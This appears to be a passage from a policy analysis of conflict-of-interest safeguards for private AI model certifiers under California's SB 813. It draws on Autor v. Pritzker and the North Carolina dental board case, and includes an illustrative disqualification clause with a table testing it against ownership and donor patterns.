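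In 2010, President Obama told agencies to stop appointing federally registered lobbyists to advisory committees. Six lobbyists sued because they wanted unpaid seats on trade advisory committees. The government replied that it could choose whose advice to take. Tatel (2014), in *Autor v. Pritzker*, wrote for a federal appeals court that the government may not deny someone a benefit because they exercise a constitutional right, even if nobody has a right to the benefit and it has no cash value. Lobbyists could still attend public meetings and hearings, but that did not change the court's conclusion.

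The court told the lower court to weigh the government's reasons for the ban against the burden on the lobbyists, but did not itself decide whether the ban was lawful. It noted that a blanket ban is harder to justify. The government then narrowed the ban to lobbyists who serve in an individual capacity, according to Justia's *Autor v. Pritzker* (2016).

A rule barring anyone who lobbied for an audit law from being a certifier would have the same weakness as Obama's ban. A safer rule would cover only those who both own a certifier and helped write the audit clause. A sponsor could still sue, because drafting a clause for a legislator is also a way of petitioning. The state could defend the rule more easily if the exclusion were short, allowed exceptions and applied only to people with a real stake.

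The judges also asked why companies could send their own employees to the trade committees but not the lobbyists they hired. A court could similarly ask why a rule meant to stop certifiers from shaping audit laws for profit would exclude a sponsor with a small stake in a certifier but admit an auditing firm that lobbied for the same clause.

Federal lobbying registration would also be a poor trigger for the rule. Tatel pointed out that people need not register if lobbying takes up no more than 20% of their time for a client, so a sponsor could avoid the rule by staying within that limit.

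### Who owns the standard?

The state could forbid anyone from owning both a certifier and a standard that competing certifiers have to use. Otherwise the owner could raise its rivals' costs, or change the standard just after they trained their staff in it. A large shareholding or a power to appoint directors should count as ownership.

This rule needs careful wording in California, where each IVO applicant proposes its own methods. If every method counted as a standard, the ban would disqualify every applicant. The ban should apply to a method only once the state requires other certifiers to use it. Even then it has a drawback, because the laboratory that invented a test may be the best at running it and would have to give up one business or the other.

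Free licensing is a milder alternative. Before a law or agency names a standard, the standard's owner would permanently let everyone use the text and any patents needed to comply, free of charge. The licence should cover all of those patents from the start, unlike SawStop's conditional promise to release one. The owner could still sell training, software and advice, and would have a head start on its rivals. Some inventors might also stop developing tests if they could not charge for them. The state could then buy the rights once for a fixed price.

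During the SB 813 debate, TechNet suggested that California build on the work of established standards bodies such as ANSI. That would make it harder for a sponsor to own the standard, but the members of those bodies have interests too, as the Hydrolevel case showed.

### Who writes the criteria?

A person with a stake in a likely applicant should not help decide what applicants must prove. A recusal rule would keep that person off the panel, or at least out of the relevant discussions and votes, but would still let them submit written evidence that rivals could read and answer. Officials would lose some quick, informal advice. SB 813 has no such rule for the working groups that will advise the agency.

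The US Supreme Court considered a much more extreme arrangement in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015, reproduced by FindLaw). Practising dentists, elected by other dentists, held six of the eight seats on the state's dental board. Many dentists, including most of the board's members at the time, earned substantial fees from whitening teeth. When other businesses began to offer the service more cheaply, dentists complained to the board, mainly about the low prices.

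The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the newcomers and their suppliers to stop, often with a warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. State law did not classify whitening as dentistry, but the letters drove non-dentists out of the market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the board of breaking competition law, and the board claimed immunity as a state agency.

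The Court ruled 6–3 against the board. If people active in a market control the board that regulates it, the board is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must actually review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not be active in the market. Justice Kennedy was concerned that people in the dentists' position can confuse their own interests with the public's, though he did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

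Even a minority can control a board through a veto, tradition or practice, according to the law firm Mintz's (2015) summary of the FTC's (2015) guidance for state boards.

The ruling removes a defence against competition claims, which a plaintiff must still prove. It does not forbid auditors from advising the state or sitting on a board. The Government Operations Agency also differs from the dental board because its officials do not sell audits. The agency's legal position would be weaker if it approved whatever a working group of certifiers gave it, because a rival shut out by the criteria could argue that the certifiers had made the decision in practice.

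The first version of SB 813 was riskier because it would have let private certifiers certify the "security vendors" that test AI models, and so influence which vendors succeeded. It would also have barred the Attorney General from modifying a certifier's plan. The committee's amendments appear to have removed the power over vendors by limiting certification to models and applications.

### Owners and funders of every certifier

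Requiring all certifiers to name their owners and main funders would avoid singling out sponsors. Each certifier could publish a list of everyone who owned at least 5% of it or supplied at least 10% of its income, along with its directors' other jobs. Journalists and rival firms could then check whether anyone on the list had campaigned for the law. SB 813 already lets the agency ask for such information, so the agency could request it in the IVO application without a new law.

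Owners could hide behind shell companies, so the rule should require the names of the people who ultimately benefit. Donors may have honest reasons for privacy, such as fear of harassment. In 2021, the US Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state. A rule limited to organisations that seek a state designation would cover far fewer donors and have a clearer purpose.

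A more recent decision favours disclosure. Mondaq reports that in September 2026 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld an Arizona law requiring large political campaigns to name donors of more than $5,000. The majority found that the law placed only a "modest burden" on free speech. The decision supports disclosure rules for certifiers but does not settle whether they would be upheld, because the Arizona law concerned elections and let donors opt out of having their money used for campaign advertising.

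### An illustrative clause

The following text is an illustration. It combines the waiting period with a waiver and a penalty for concealment.

> (a) A "sponsor" is a person or organisation outside the legislature that proposed this Act or drafted a substantial part of its audit provisions. Supporting, opposing or commenting on the Act does not by itself make someone a sponsor.
>
> (b) An organisation is an "affiliate" if any of the following controls it, owns at least 5% of it, or supplies more than 20% of its yearly income: a sponsor, a sponsor's director or officer, or a donor of more than 20% of a sponsor's yearly income. A tie counts if it existed at any time since one year before the Act was introduced.
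>
> (c) The agency shall not designate a sponsor or an affiliate as a certifier until three years after this Act takes effect.
>
> (d) The agency may waive paragraph (c) for one year at a time if too few other qualified certifiers are available. It shall first publish its reasons and any conditions, and accept comments for 30 days.
>
> (e) An applicant that knowingly conceals a tie described in paragraph (b) shall lose its designation for five years and pay a civil penalty of up to twice the fees it received as a certifier.

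The 5% threshold matches the one Illinois uses in asking privately held developers to name their owners. Three years is how long a certifier's designation lasted in the first version of SB 813. The 20% thresholds are a guess at how much money gives a donor real influence. The definition in paragraph (a) does not depend on the "source" line in a bill analysis, because a group could stay off that line by asking an ally to act as the official sponsor.

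| Pattern | Result under the clause | Does it catch too much or too little? |
|---|---|---|
| A sponsor's founder owns 30% of a company that sells testing tools | No bar, because the company needs no designation | Too little, if developers buy the tools to comply with the law |
| A non-profit sponsor has no certifier | No bar, unless the sponsor itself applies | About right, but it misses a sponsor that collects fees from certifiers |
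| A donor supplies 30% of a sponsor's income and 40% of a certifier's | The certifier must wait three years | Too much, if the certifier is a non-profit and the donor expects no return |
| An auditor lobbies for a register of auditors | No bar if it only lobbied | Arguably too little, since it may profit as much as a sponsor would |

Extending the ban to tool sellers would be difficult because the state does not license them, and it would deprive developers of useful products. Disclosure suits this pattern better. If the bill analysis reported the founder's shares, legislators could ask whether free tools would do the same job.

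The second pattern would have covered Fathom's 2025 plan. Fathom could have sponsored the bill and then either waited three years or applied for a waiver. The clause would not apply if Fathom instead charged other certifiers for membership, because paragraph (b) counts money a sponsor pays to a certifier but not money a certifier pays to a sponsor. Adding membership fees to paragraph (b) would close this gap, although a small subscription should not disqualify anyone.

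The donor in the third pattern shows the weakness of fixed percentages. A foundation that funds both organisations out of concern about AI would trigger the ban, but an investor who provided 15% of the sponsor's income and owned 60% of a commercial certifier would not. A better clause might treat grants more leniently than shares and set a lower threshold for campaign donors who own part of a certifier.

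The clause leaves out the auditor in the fourth pattern to protect its right to petition. For example, BABL AI's chief executive testified for AB 1405, and the clause would not count that against the firm. An auditor that drafted the bill would be a sponsor, but the clause would still not keep it off a register, because registration does not count as designation. Where registration is compulsory, the clause should not block it, because a three-year ban would close an existing business instead of denying it a new advantage.

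The look-back period can also be unfair. A founder who gave her shares back for nothing six months before the bill's introduction would still make the company an affiliate. The waiver as written would not help her, because it applies only when there is a shortage of certifiers. An exception for shares returned without profit before the drafting began would fix this.

### Would exclusion waste scarce expertise?

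Justice Alito made a version of this objection in his dissent in the dental case. He wrote that a board of accountants would be less likely to favour dentists but would know little about dentistry. He also asked how a state could tell who was active in a market, for example if members stopped practising during a short term on the board and then returned. The same uncertainty would arise with an AI evaluator who took a year's leave to advise the state.

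The shortage of AI auditors strengthens his point. If only three organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, excluding one may delay the tests or leave them to less capable people. But the shortage also lets a sponsor gain more. Fathom's estimate that few organisations were qualified could justify letting Fathom certify AI models, but the same estimate made opponents worry that the bill would favour Fathom.

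A time limit helps because the shortage of experts should ease as more people learn the work. But the clause still excludes the affiliate in the first years, when experts are hardest to find. It applies to organisations, though, so an expert could leave an affiliate and immediately work for another certifier. Her knowledge would remain available, but the affiliate's equipment and the experience of a team that has worked together for years might not.

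Waivers deal with the early years more directly, but an agency under pressure to start on time might grant one to every applicant. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons would make this harder. If it wrote that nobody else could test for biological risks, a university laboratory that had done such tests for two years could object. The 30-day comment period would delay the first audits slightly, and an applicant might have to reveal something about its methods.

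A waiver could also let the agency keep using an affiliate's experts while removing most of the profit. The agency might let the affiliate work if the sponsor's officer gave up her dividends for the year and agreed that any shares she sold that year would go back to the company at their earlier value. She could still draw a normal salary for testing models. If she refused, the agency would have to decide whether it needed her company badly enough to let her profit, and explain its decision publicly.
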